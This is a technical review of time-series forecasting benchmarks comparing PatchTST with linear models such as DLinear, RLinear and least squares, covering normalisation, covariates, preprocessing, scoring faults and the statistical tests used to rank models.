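PatchTST ranked well ahead of DLinear when Abdelmalak and colleagues selected a look-back window for each model separately. Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) had designed PatchTST in direct response to the linear baselines. *A Time Series Is Worth 64 Words*, their paper, kept the standard Transformer almost unchanged but altered its input, and reported lower errors than DLinear in nearly every test. PatchTST also normalises its input and DLinear does not, so it was unclear how much of the improvement came from the Transformer. DLinear may also have been the wrong linear model to compare it with.

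### How PatchTST makes a forecast

PatchTST forecasts each channel separately. On Traffic, with a look-back window of 336 hours, it splits the input into 862 series, one per road sensor. It then subtracts each window's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and reverses this scaling at the end.

Next, it repeats the last value eight times at the end of the window and cuts the result into patches of 16 values, each starting eight values after the one before. For a window of *L* values, patches of length *P* and a step of *S*, the number of patches is

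$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{L-P}{S} \right\rfloor + 2 .$$

A window of 336 gives 42 patches, and a window of 512 gives the 64 "words" of the paper's title.

A learned linear map turns each patch into a token, and PatchTST adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. Attention and feed-forward layers then process the 42 tokens. The network concatenates them into one vector and applies a linear map that produces the whole horizon at once. All channels share the same weights.

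Like the linear baselines, PatchTST shares weights across channels, forecasts the whole horizon directly and ends in a linear map. It mainly differs by adding nonlinear layers before that map.

Patching makes long windows practical because attention has far fewer pairs of tokens to process. In Nie and colleagues' timing test on Traffic, patching cut training time from 10,040 seconds to 464.

They also changed the input step by step on Traffic at horizon 96:

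| Model and input | Window | Tokens | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, one token per hour | 96 | 96 | 0.518 |
| PatchTST, one token for every fourth hour | 380 | 96 | 0.447 |
| PatchTST, one token per hour | 336 | 336 | 0.397 |
| PatchTST with patches | 336 | 42 | 0.367 |
| DLinear | 336 | – | 0.410 |

The longer window accounts for 0.121 of the 0.151 improvement, and patching accounts for the other 0.030. Even without patches, the network was slightly more accurate than DLinear.

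Keeping the channels separate mattered more. When Nie and colleagues combined all channels in each token, the MSE at horizon 96 rose from 0.367 to 0.595 on Traffic and from 0.130 to 0.196 on Electricity, much worse than DLinear on both. On Weather it rose only from 0.152 to 0.168, still below DLinear's 0.176. Much of the gap between PatchTST and the older Transformers thus comes from channel separation, which DLinear already used.

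### The reported margin over DLinear

PatchTST with 42 patches received 336 past steps, the same as DLinear, so this comparison avoids the unequal windows of the 2022 test. Its MSE was lower than DLinear's in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and horizon, equal in one and higher in one. The table gives averages over the four horizons and omits ILI, where the margin was 29%.

| Dataset | PatchTST | DLinear | PatchTST's margin |
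|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.162 | 0.166 | 2.7% |
| Traffic | 0.396 | 0.434 | 8.7% |
| Weather | 0.230 | 0.246 | 6.7% |
| ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.423 | 1.3% |
| ETTh2 | 0.331 | 0.431 | 23.3% |
| ETTm1 | 0.352 | 0.357 | 1.4% |
| ETTm2 | 0.258 | 0.267 | 3.6% |

PatchTST's large margin on ETTh2 depends on which linear baseline it is compared with. Nie and colleagues took DLinear's scores from Zeng and colleagues' study but left out NLinear, which subtracts the last value of each window. At horizon 720, PatchTST's MSE of 0.379 is 37% below DLinear's 0.605 but only 4% below NLinear's 0.394.

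Nie and colleagues also argue that a Transformer can benefit from pretraining in a way that a linear model cannot. They hid 40% of the patches, trained PatchTST to fill them in, and then trained it further to forecast. On Traffic at horizon 96, the pretrained model reached an MSE of 0.352, about 2% lower than the 0.360 from ordinary training with the same 512-step window.

### RLinear and the role of normalisation

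Li, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting*, gave a linear model the same kind of normalisation as PatchTST. This model, RLinear, is the linear baseline that matches Comb on M4. On ETTh1, RLinear's average MSE was 0.408, compared with 0.420 for PatchTST in their own runs.

They also tried a version of PatchTST whose attention layers kept their random starting weights, so that only the rest of the network learned. With a window and a horizon of 336 steps, the three models scored as follows:

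| Dataset | RLinear | PatchTST | PatchTST with random, untrained attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.431 | 0.429 |
| ETTh2 | 0.325 | 0.331 | 0.328 |
| ETTm1 | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.371 |
| ETTm2 | 0.273 | 0.276 | 0.280 |

Training the attention layers made almost no difference. TimesNet's error on ETTh1 even fell from 0.493 to 0.428 when its middle layers stayed random. On these datasets, most of the accuracy seems to come from the final linear map.

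Li and colleagues explain why a linear map can forecast so well. If a series repeats exactly and the input window covers at least one full cycle, the map can forecast it perfectly by copying the value from one cycle earlier. Trends are harder, because the copied value comes from a time when the level was different.

Normalisation makes trends look alike, so the windows 1, 2, 3 and 101, 102, 103 both become −1.22, 0, 1.22. A model that has learned to continue this pattern with 2.45 will forecast 4 for the first window and 104 for the second once it reverses the scaling. A plain linear map could produce the same forecasts by giving the three values weights of 0, −1 and 2. Normalisation therefore makes suitable weights easier to find in training, but it doesn't give the linear model a new ability.

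Li and colleagues acknowledge that RLinear did not beat the more complex models on Weather and Electricity. They attribute this to channels having different cycles, which one set of shared weights handles poorly. They found that a longer window helps, and separate weights for each channel might also help. The ETT results therefore cannot show whether attention is useful on larger datasets.

### Why the popular linear models are almost the same

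By 2024, researchers had published several linear forecasters, each presented as an improvement on the others. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, worked out which forecasts each of them can produce. They found only three slightly different families, where **b** is a constant added to each forecast step and σ is the standard deviation of the window:

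| Models | Forecast | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, DLinear, FITS | *W***x** + **b** | None |
| NLinear | *W***x** + **b** | The weights for each step add up to 1 |
| RLinear | *W***x** + σ**b** | The weights for each step add up to 1 |

For DLinear and NLinear, this follows from their formulas. FITS converts the window into frequencies, applies a linear map to them and converts the result back. Each of these steps is linear, so the whole model is too. Toner and Darlow prove that FITS can also produce every linear forecast, provided that it doesn't filter out high frequencies and the window is no more than two steps shorter than the horizon.

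For RLinear, write μ for the mean of the window and *A* for the weights that the model applies after scaling. Then

$$\hat{\mathbf y} = \mu\mathbf 1 + \sigma\left[A\,\frac{\mathbf x-\mu\mathbf 1}{\sigma}+\mathbf b\right] = \mu\mathbf 1 + A(\mathbf x-\mu\mathbf 1) + \sigma\mathbf b .$$

The division by σ cancels out, except in the constant term. Adding a constant to every value in the window changes only μ, so the forecast shifts by the same amount, as it does in NLinear. The weights on the original values therefore sum to 1.

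All these models normally minimise squared error. For a linear model, squared error as a function of the weights is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point as long as the training data are varied enough. Models in the same family should therefore end up with the same weights if they train for long enough. There is also a formula for that lowest point, known as ordinary least squares. If the columns of *X* are the training windows, each with a 1 added for the constant, and the columns of *Y* are the values that followed, then

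$$\hat W = Y X^{\top}\left(X X^{\top}\right)^{-1}.$$

NLinear and RLinear have similar formulas after a change of inputs.

Toner and Darlow checked this on ETTh1 by training four linear models with normalisation for 50 passes through the data. The learned weights nearly matched the least squares solution. They then compared the models on eight datasets at four horizons. Least squares did better in 23 of the 32 settings, even though it had no protection against overfitting.

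On large datasets, the choice of linear model hardly matters. All nine variants had an MSE between 0.385 and 0.387 on Traffic at horizon 96. On ETTh2 at horizon 720, however, the MSE was 0.900 for plain least squares, 0.664 for DLinear and 0.380 for least squares with normalisation. DLinear can represent the same forecasts as plain least squares, so its lower error must have come from stopping training before it fully fitted the training data.

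Least squares is a useful baseline because it has no learning rate to set badly and can't be stopped too early. Published scores suggest it is competitive with PatchTST on some large datasets. On Weather at horizon 96, least squares with normalisation scored 0.141 and the 64-patch version of PatchTST scored 0.149. On Traffic, PatchTST was ahead, with 0.360 against 0.385. But these figures come from different papers and probably from windows of different lengths.

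### The controlled test of 2026

In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) tested PatchTST and the linear models using the same procedure. They used four datasets: Electricity, Weather, Traffic and Solar, which contains the power output of 137 solar plants recorded every ten minutes. They trained the models on the first 70% of each dataset, validated on the next 10% and tested on the last 20%. The window was 336 steps for every dataset except Solar, where it was 96.

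They tuned the size of each network and ran it from three random starting points. They included least squares in two versions, one with the same weights for all series and one fitted to each series separately. Both had a penalty on large weights. For comparison, they also built plain networks that differed only in how they process the past, including a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no attention. The MSE at horizon 96 was as follows:

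| Model | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, separate weights | 0.134 | 0.144 | 0.426 | 0.223 |
| Least squares, shared weights | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.410 | 0.222 |
| DLinear | 0.140 | 0.173 | 0.407 | 0.246 |
| PatchTST | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.345 | 0.197 |
| TimeMixer | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.373 | 0.199 |
| MLP | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.376 | 0.194 |
| Plain Transformer | 0.129 | 0.149 | 0.362 | 0.203 |

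The best linear model differs by dataset. The next table shows how far PatchTST's MSE is below that of the best linear model at each horizon. A minus sign means PatchTST did worse.

| Dataset | Horizon 96 | 192 | 336 | 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 6.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Weather | −2.8% | −3.7% | −2.9% | −1.9% |
| Traffic | 15.2% | 8.8% | 8.5% | 5.6% |
| Solar | 11.3% | 8.8% | 7.4% | 8.9% |

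PatchTST clearly beats the linear models on Traffic and Solar and has a smaller lead on Electricity. The sharp drop on Traffic after horizon 96 may be due to tuning, since Moretti and colleagues chose the settings at that horizon and reused them for the longer ones.

On Weather, least squares with separate weights has a lower MSE than every network in the table. PatchTST's score varied by about 0.001 between runs, so an unlucky initialization can't explain the gap of 0.004. PatchTST's mean absolute error, however, is 0.195, 7% lower than the 0.209 of least squares. The linear model therefore appears to be better at avoiding large errors.

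The MLP also beats every linear model on Electricity, Traffic and Solar, so a network needs some nonlinearity to improve on the linear models here, but it doesn't need attention. PatchTST is a further 8% better than the MLP on Traffic, but it takes 34 milliseconds per training batch on Electricity, compared with 19 for DLinear.

### Whether the linear models received covariates

Moretti and colleagues state that all models had access to the same covariates, which encode the time and date as smooth waves. In their appendix, they explain how they fed these into DLinear, PatchTST and the other networks, but they don't describe doing so for least squares.

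The scores suggest that least squares did not use the hour and the day as covariates. On Traffic, the version with shared weights scored 0.410, 0.423, 0.436 and 0.466 at the four horizons. These exactly match the published DLinear scores that Nie and colleagues list, which involve no covariates. Adding the hour and the day would probably have changed the least squares scores at least slightly.

This probably had little effect on Traffic. DLinear did receive covariates in this test, and its MSE of 0.407 was less than 1% lower. In a linear model with shared weights, the time of day can only add the same amount to the forecast for every road, regardless of recent traffic. In a nonlinear network, the time of day can also change how recent traffic affects the forecast, so covariates could help it more.

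PatchTST's original scores for a 336-step window also allow a comparison in which neither side uses covariates. At horizon 96, PatchTST then beats the best least squares model by 3% on Electricity instead of 7%, and by 10% on Traffic instead of 15%. On Weather, it is 6% worse. Some of PatchTST's lead in the 2026 test may therefore come from its extra inputs, although the two versions of PatchTST also differ in tuning.

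The Solar result is less clear. Moretti and colleagues report an MSE of 0.223 for least squares with separate weights in their main comparison but 0.286 in another, although they give the window as 96 steps in both. A longer window in the main comparison could explain the difference, as could covariates. DLinear is the safer reference here because it received covariates. PatchTST's MSE is 20% below DLinear's, so its lead on Solar may be larger than 11%.

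### Covariates and per-series weights matter as much as architecture

Researchers usually credit a new network's lower error to its architecture. Moretti and colleagues tested how much other choices contribute by adding and removing them one at a time. In one test they removed covariates, and in another they gave networks a few learned numbers for each series so that an otherwise shared model could treat the series differently.

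The table shows how each choice affects the plain Transformer's MSE at horizon 96. The last column gives the difference between the best and worst of four plain designs: the MLP, a convolutional network, the Transformer and a variant with attention at several time scales.

| Dataset | Adding covariates | Adding per-series numbers | Changing the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −12% | −10% | 1% |
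| Weather | −5% | −14% | 1% |
| Traffic | −13% | +6% | 4% |
| Solar | −5% | −4% | 7% |

On three of the four datasets, both choices mattered more than the architecture. The comparison is approximate because the first two columns come from runs with a 96-step window and the last mostly from runs with 336 steps. Covariates may matter less with a longer window, which already contains the same hour of the previous week.

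Adding covariates also lowered PatchTST's MSE, from 0.383 to 0.355 on Traffic and from 0.225 to 0.196 on Solar. Crossformer's results hardly changed on any dataset.

Such choices can reverse a ranking. On Electricity, Crossformer had a lower error than iTransformer (0.146 against 0.154) when neither had per-series numbers. When both had them, iTransformer had the lower error (0.139 against 0.141). Comparing one model with them to the other without them would be a poor test of the architectures.

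For linear models, separate weights for each channel had the largest effect on Weather, where they lowered the MSE of least squares from 0.195 to 0.161 with a 96-step window. Weather's channels measure different things, such as temperature and humidity, so the best weights for past values differ between them. On Traffic, where every sensor measures road occupancy, separate weights made almost no difference with the same window.

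Adding a label for each series to the shared linear model did not help on Weather either. In a linear model, a label only shifts the forecasts for that series up or down and does not change the weights on its past values.

Sun, Wu and Boning (2025), in *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need*, had found the same pattern on Weather. Separate linear models had a lower MSE than three networks at all four horizons, and they also won on Exchange. These results call for some caution because Sun and colleagues chose the window for each series that did best on the test data, a practice they themselves criticise. On seven other datasets, their own simple network came first in 19 of 28 comparisons when they chose windows on the test data and in 24 when they used validation data.

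Moretti and colleagues also tested attention between series by replacing it in iTransformer with an ordinary feed-forward layer. With a 96-step window, the MSE at horizon 96 stayed within 1% on Electricity, Weather and Traffic and fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on Solar. With a 720-step window, the version with attention did slightly better on Traffic and Solar. Attention between series contributed little to accuracy in most of these tests, although iTransformer's designers present it as the model's central feature.

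### What the proposed model card would disclose

To make such differences visible, Moretti and colleagues propose that every forecasting paper include a short form, which they call a model card. Authors would fill in:

- the length of the look-back window, how the model handles missing values and whether it can forecast series it has not seen in training
- which weights all series share and which belong to a single series
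- how the model scales its input and which covariates it receives
- how it processes the past, how it combines different series, and how the computing cost grows with the number of steps and series

Moretti and colleagues' sample card for PatchTST on Electricity lists a 336-step window, shared weights, two kinds of normalisation and no covariates. This makes it clear that the card does not describe the version in their comparison, which did receive covariates. A card for that version would also clarify whether it had per-series numbers. They describe PatchTST as fully shared in one appendix, but write in another that all models in the comparison had per-series numbers.

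The card doesn't list the time spent tuning settings or the method used to score the test data, either of which can change a comparison.

Comparing complete packages is enough to show whether PatchTST forecasts better than least squares on Traffic, but crediting attention with the difference requires keeping everything else the same. A company that needs forecasts will use the whole package, including normalisation and covariates, so it can reasonably judge the package by its accuracy alone. The M competitions also judged complete methods, and they taught forecasters a lot. Moretti and colleagues accept that such contests can drive progress but argue that they don't reveal which part of a winning method to reuse.

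### Preprocessing can reverse the order

A study from October 2026 applied a similar test to M4. Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, ran eleven models on about 29,000 quarterly, weekly, daily and hourly series. They prepared each series in 16 ways, by switching four steps on or off:

- a Box-Cox transformation, which evens out fluctuations that grow with the level
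- seasonal differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the same season in the previous cycle
- first differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous step
- scaling to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1

Without any of these steps, PatchTST had a slightly lower average MASE than linear regression. First differencing reversed the order:

| Model | MASE without preprocessing | Lowest MASE with one method for all series |
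|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2.87 | 2.27 |
| PatchTST | 2.77 | 2.48 |
| MLP | 31.88 | 2.21 |
| Informer | 106.75 | 2.25 |
| Theta | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.25 | 2.18 |

PatchTST already normalises its windows, so it has less to gain from preprocessing. Galindo Padilha and colleagues argue that a benchmark without preprocessing favours models that have it built in. The MLP and Informer results support this, since both went from useless to competitive without changes to the network.

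The improvement in linear regression from differencing also fits Toner and Darlow's analysis. A linear regression that forecasts changes adds a weighted sum of recent changes to the last value, so its weights on the original values must add up to 1, as they must in NLinear. The improvement also makes it more plausible that DLinear does worse than Naive2 on M4 because it doesn't adjust for the level of each series.

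However, this is a weak test of PatchTST. Quarterly series make up more than 80% of the sample, and the models received only four past values for them, while a standard patch has 16. Galindo Padilha and colleagues took the window lengths and other settings from earlier benchmarks without tuning them. Theta without preprocessing also beat the best results of both PatchTST and linear regression.

Their largest reported reductions in error, 27% to 87%, come from giving each series its own best preprocessing. They identified the best method from the test results, which a forecaster would not have. The lowest of 16 noisy errors will look good even if none of the 16 methods is better on average.

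### Test windows that the code leaves out

Some comparisons also contain a scoring fault. Test code usually processes windows in batches, and some published code discards the last batch if it is incomplete. TFB, a 2024 forecasting benchmark paper, documented this fault.

On ETTh2, the usual test period has 2,880 hours. With a horizon of 336, this gives 2,880 − 336 + 1 = 2,545 test windows. The number that the faulty code leaves out depends on the batch size:

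| Batch size | Windows scored | Windows left out | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2,528 | 17 | 0.7% |
| 128 | 2,432 | 113 | 4.4% |
| 512 | 2,048 | 497 | 19.5% |

Test windows normally stay in time order, so the missing ones come from the end of the recording. If the series drifts, these may be the hardest to forecast, so a larger batch could make a model look more accurate. Two models with different batch sizes would also be scored on different test periods. Scoring the incomplete batch is an easy fix, but scores copied from older work may still contain the error.

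Moretti and colleagues used one batch size per dataset, so even if their code had this fault, it would have left out the same windows for every network.

### What a small PatchTST learns

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, examined PatchTST's internals to find out why linear models keep up with it. Researchers have found that language models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. If PatchTST did the same, that would suggest that forecasting on these datasets requires complex internal representations.

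Yıldırım first trained a version of PatchTST with one layer instead of the published three. He then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations inside its feed-forward part. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a learned dictionary. If many features overlap, a larger dictionary should separate them better and preserve more of the information needed for forecasting.

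When Yıldırım replaced the layer's activations with versions rebuilt from the dictionary, the forecast error differed by an average of only 0.2% between a dictionary half the size of the layer and one four times its size. He also multiplied the strength of the ten most active dictionary entries by five, which moved the forecasts by an average of 0.03 standard deviations.

Yıldırım concludes that a network can do well on these benchmarks without superposition and that this helps explain why linear models are competitive. The result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that PatchTST loses little accuracy on the ETT datasets when its attention layers keep their random initial weights. But Yıldırım examined only the feed-forward activations, so the attention layers may contain structure that he did not look for. He also trained each network from a single random starting point.

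The small network's average MSE is within 1% of the published PatchTST's on Weather and Electricity but 9% higher on ETTh2. On Traffic, its MSE is 0.423, compared with 0.396 for the published PatchTST and 0.434 for DLinear, so it loses most of PatchTST's lead over DLinear. Yıldırım used one training recipe for all datasets, while Nie and colleagues tuned theirs for each, so the small network's lower accuracy on Traffic could come from the missing layers or from the missing tuning.

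## Five leading models retuned on 14 datasets

A new network can look better than it is if the models it is compared with are badly tuned. To rule this out, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, tuned eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks. They concluded that slight changes to the set-up or the error measure can overturn the belief that new models are advancing the state of the art. The scores below come from their preprint, *Position* (2025), which covers five of these models and more than 3,500 networks.

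The five models are DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer. iTransformer turns each channel's whole look-back window into one token and applies attention between channels. TimeXer is a 2024 Transformer designed to use outside variables as well as the series itself. DLinear, a linear model, is the only simple baseline among the five, so the test includes no naive or statistical baseline.

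Seven of the 14 datasets come from the usual long-horizon benchmark: the four ETT datasets, Electricity, Weather and Exchange. The other seven are much longer recordings, with 400,000 to 3.8 million time steps. They include brain activity (MotorImagery and TDBrain), air quality, rainfall and pedestrian counts. To save time on the longer datasets, Brigato and colleagues used only windows that start 100 steps apart.

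For each model and dataset, they tried 40 combinations of settings, then trained the chosen version from three random starting points at each of the four horizons. The search took 5 × 14 × 40 = 2,800 networks and the final scores took 5 × 14 × 4 × 3 = 840, for a total of 3,640. They evidently used the same settings at every horizon, since a separate search for each would have taken 11,200 networks.

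The search covered four window lengths from 96 to 720 steps, four learning rates, up to four layers and six layer widths. DLinear has no layers or widths to choose, so it had only 16 combinations, all of which 40 trials can cover. The three Transformers had 384 combinations each, so 40 trials covered about a tenth of them. Giving each model 40 trials therefore favored DLinear.

### High win rates and nearly equal ranks

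*Position* contrasts its results with those in the models' original papers, where PatchTST came first in 87.5% of comparisons and TimeMixer in up to 93.8% on MSE. These leads disappeared when Brigato and colleagues tested the five models together. The table gives the MSE averaged over four horizons and three runs.

| Dataset | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
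| ETTh1 | 0.474 | 0.414 | 0.424 | 0.429 | 0.425 |
| ETTh2 | 0.485 | 0.379 | 0.378 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| ETTm1 | 0.403 | 0.394 | 0.408 | 0.432 | 0.412 |
| ETTm2 | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.166 | 0.162 | 0.168 |
| Electricity | 0.162 | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.156 | 0.170 |
| Weather | 0.244 | 0.225 | 0.239 | 0.231 | 0.224 |
| Exchange | 0.775 | 0.738 | 0.700 | 33,705 | 0.697 |
| MotorImagery | 4.592 | 3.775 | 1.692 | 3.869 | 3.649 |
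| TDBrain | 1.151 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.970 |
| BeijingAir | 0.583 | 0.864 | 0.580 | 0.592 | 0.582 |
| BenzeneConcentration | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.092 |
| AustraliaRainfall | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.849 | 0.853 | 0.847 |
| KDDCup2018 | 0.997 | 1.086 | 1.088 | 1.035 | 1.045 |
| PedestrianCounts | 0.298 | 0.291 | 0.295 | 0.292 | 0.311 |
| Average rank | 3.21 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 | 2.93 |

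(For TimeMixer on Electricity, the preprint's full results repeat the ETTm2 average by mistake. The 0.156 above comes from another of its tables.)

Each model comes first on two or three of the 14 datasets, if the near tie on BenzeneConcentration counts as a win for TimeMixer. All five average ranks are close to 3, the middle rank among five models.

The high win rates in the original papers may be correct, because each paper compared its model mostly with older ones. This explanation fits TimeMixer less well. Its own paper consistently ranked it above PatchTST and iTransformer, but here it beats each of them on seven of the 14 datasets.

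A model can also rank first because the paper leaves strong competitors out of its comparison. Brigato and colleagues point out that the TimeXer paper left out TimeMixer, which was already available. Papers on recent leading models tend to omit N-BEATS, which was among the top three methods in a 2024 benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

### What tuning did for DLinear

The preprint uses Weather at horizon 96 to show how much a baseline can gain from tuning. DLinear had an MSE of 0.198 with the same standard settings as the other models and 0.168 after the search, a 15% reduction. Earlier papers report a similar difference, with about 0.196 for standard settings and 0.176 for tuned ones. The new score makes the 0.374 that Abdelmalak and colleagues reported for DLinear on this task look even more like an error.

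PatchTST scored 0.146 in the same test, 26% better than the untuned DLinear but only 13% better than the tuned one.

Standard settings usually include the 96-step window, which Brigato and colleagues also describe as a known disadvantage for DLinear.

Their own DLinear scores are not always good, however. To check their implementation, they compared it with published results, but they averaged the four ETT datasets first. Those averages agree well, while the individual datasets do not:

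| Dataset | DLinear, published in 2022 | DLinear, retuned | PatchTST, published in 2022 | PatchTST, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.423 | 0.474 | 0.417 | 0.414 |
| ETTh2 | 0.431 | 0.485 | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| ETTm1 | 0.357 | 0.403 | 0.352 | 0.394 |
| ETTm2 | 0.267 | 0.151 | 0.258 | 0.156 |
| Average | 0.370 | 0.378 | 0.340 | 0.336 |

Both models' errors are about 40% below the published values on ETTm2 and above them on ETTh2 and ETTm1. Because both models' errors shift in the same direction on each dataset, a difference in the data, such as a different test period, is a more likely cause than tuning. Such a difference would not make the comparison between the five models unfair.

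On ETTh1, only DLinear got worse. It is level with the best model at horizon 96, with an MSE of 0.370, but at horizon 336 its MSE is 0.543, compared with 0.422 for PatchTST. Settings chosen for a short horizon may have suited it badly at longer ones. This probably did not affect the overall ranking much, because DLinear's average rank at horizon 96 alone is also 3.21.

The check did not include Exchange, where the scores are stranger. DLinear has an MSE of 2.210 at horizon 336 but only 0.568 at horizon 720, which should be harder to forecast. Zeng and colleagues reported 0.305 and 0.643 for DLinear at those horizons. Their naive rule, Repeat, which repeats the last exchange rate, also scored 0.305 at horizon 336, while the best of the five retuned models scored 0.885. If the test periods match, Repeat beats all five models at every horizon except 720, where only DLinear beats it. Including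 a naive baseline in the retuned comparison would have shown this directly.

### How one dataset or horizon changes the winner

Many papers rank models by their average MSE over all datasets. iTransformer ranks first by that measure with 0.570, 20% below TimeXer's 0.712. Nearly all of this lead comes from MotorImagery, where errors are several times larger than elsewhere and iTransformer's MSE is less than half of any other model's.

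Without MotorImagery, iTransformer averages 0.483 and TimeXer 0.486. With the best of each model's three runs instead of their mean, TimeXer is ahead, at 0.473 against 0.477. The winner therefore depends on whether MotorImagery is included and whether the comparison uses the mean or the best run.

TimeMixer's average has the same weakness in an extreme form. On Exchange at horizon 336, its best run scored 1.578, but its mean over three runs is 134,815, so at least one run evidently failed. That mean raises TimeMixer's average over all 14 datasets to 2,408, while its average rank is an unremarkable 3.00. Demšar, whose 2006 article on comparing machine learning methods is the preprint's main statistical reference, warned that one total failure can outweigh fair results everywhere else.

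Leaving out a horizon can have a similar effect. On the seven standard datasets, the averages over all four horizons are 0.353 for PatchTST and TimeXer, 0.354 for iTransformer and 0.385 for DLinear. Without horizon 336, DLinear ranks first with 0.310, ahead of PatchTST with 0.329.

The Exchange dataset alone causes this reversal. Dropping horizon 336 removes DLinear's odd score of 2.210 but keeps horizon 720, where its MSE of 0.568 is far below the next best model's 1.46. If Exchange is also left out, PatchTST leads again, with 0.284 against DLinear's 0.312. The three-horizon result is therefore poor evidence for linear models, although its averages are calculated correctly.

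### iPatch and the Friedman test

Brigato and colleagues built their own model, iPatch, to show how easily a new model can look like the best one. It combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. It cuts the window into segments, usually one day long, and applies attention first across the channels within each segment, then across the segments within each channel.

iPatch has the best average rank of the six models, 3.07, and the second-best average MSE, 0.604. A paper could have presented it as a new leader on those figures. Brigato and colleagues instead tested whether the differences in rank were larger than chance would produce.

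The Friedman test starts by ranking the models on each dataset. If all *k* models are equally good, their average ranks *R<sub>j</sub>* over *N* datasets should all be close to (*k* + 1)/2. The test statistic measures how far they are from it:

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

The average ranks are 3.71 for both DLinear and iTransformer, 3.57 for TimeMixer, 3.50 for PatchTST, 3.43 for TimeXer and 3.07 for iPatch. The squares of these ranks add up to 73.786. With 14 datasets and six models, the Friedman statistic is therefore 4 × (73.786 − 73.5) = 1.14, below the 11.07 needed for significance at the 5% level.

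The corresponding p-value is 0.95, which means that six equally good models would produce ranks at least this uneven in 95% of such tests. iPatch's first place is therefore no evidence that it is the best model.

### Counting wins with the sign test

The sign test compares two models by counting the datasets on which each one wins. If they are equally good, each dataset is like the toss of a coin. PatchTST beat DLinear on eight of 14 datasets. The probability that one of two equal models wins at least eight is

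$$p = 2\sum_{w=8}^{14}\binom{14}{w}\left(\frac12\right)^{14} = 2\times\frac{6{,}476}{16{,}384} = 0.79 .$$

The factor of 2 is needed because either model could have come out ahead by chance. Only a 7–7 split is more even than 8–6, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in 79% of 14-dataset comparisons.

*Position* reports one significant difference among the 15 pairs of models. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 datasets, for which the preprint gives a p-value of 0.05 and concludes that iPatch is statistically better. The exact calculation gives a slightly different answer:

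$$p = 2\times\frac{364+91+14+1}{16{,}384} = 0.057$$

Winning on 11 of 14 datasets is not significant at the 5% level, which requires 12 wins. The preprint probably relied on a table of critical values in Demšar's article, which gives a two-sided threshold of 11 wins for 14 datasets. Demšar's worked example has the same score of 11 out of 14. The table's threshold matches a common large-sample approximation, 7 + 1.96 × √14/2 = 10.7, rounded up to 11, but 14 datasets are too few for the approximation to be accurate.

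A one-sided test would give a p-value of 0.029. One could defend that choice, since the aim was to improve on iTransformer, but the preprint describes a two-sided test.

The difference between 0.05 and 0.057 matters little, but the number of comparisons is a more serious problem. If all six models were equally good, about 0.86 of the 15 pairs would, on average, reach a score of 11–3 or more in either direction, so finding one such pair is about what chance would produce.

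Demšar also recommends comparing individual pairs only if the Friedman test finds a difference, and here it found none. In the preprint's defense, iPatch against iTransformer was the natural comparison to plan in advance, because iPatch is a modified iTransformer. A single planned comparison needs no correction for the other 14 pairs.

The margins weaken the claim further. Three of iPatch's 11 wins, on ETTh2, TDBrain and AustraliaRainfall, are by less than 0.2%. Its three losses are larger, with an MSE 5% higher than iTransformer's on Electricity, 12% higher on Exchange and 26% higher on MotorImagery.

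The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Demšar prefers to the sign test, takes the sizes of the differences into account. It ranks the 14 differences from 1 (smallest) to 14 (largest) and adds up the ranks separately for wins and losses. iPatch's wins add up to 68 and its losses to 37, with either absolute or percentage differences. The smaller sum would have to be 21 or less for a significant result, so the evidence that iPatch improves on iTransformer is weak.

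### Why no significant difference does not mean equal

The results support the claim that no model has a proven overall lead, but they do not show that the models are equally good. As Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time for a Change*, a test that fails to find a difference can't provide evidence that there is none.

Such tests also have little power with only 14 datasets. If one model is truly better on 70% of all datasets of this kind, it has only a 16% chance of winning on at least 12 of the 14, the number the exact sign test needs for significance. Even a model that is better on 80% of datasets has less than a 50% chance of reaching 12 wins.

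Both tests assume independent datasets, but ETTh1 and ETTm1 contain readings from the same electrical transformer at different intervals, and ETTh2 and ETTm2 both contain readings from a second transformer. The effective number of datasets is therefore even lower.

PatchTST and DLinear have a close 8–6 record, but such a record can come from two models that are good at different things. The two are more than 1% apart on all 14 datasets. PatchTST's MSE is 22% lower on ETTh2 and 15% lower on TDBrain, while DLinear's is 8% lower on KDDCup2018 and 26% lower on BenzeneConcentration.

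One of DLinear's six wins also depends on an unstable PatchTST run. On BeijingAir at horizon 96, PatchTST's mean MSE is 1.667, but its best run scored 0.518. If we count only each model's best run, PatchTST wins on BeijingAir and leads DLinear by nine datasets to five. The gap in average rank also widens, with PatchTST at 2.71 and DLinear at 3.43. The difference is still not significant, and a practitioner may reasonably count occasional failures against a model.

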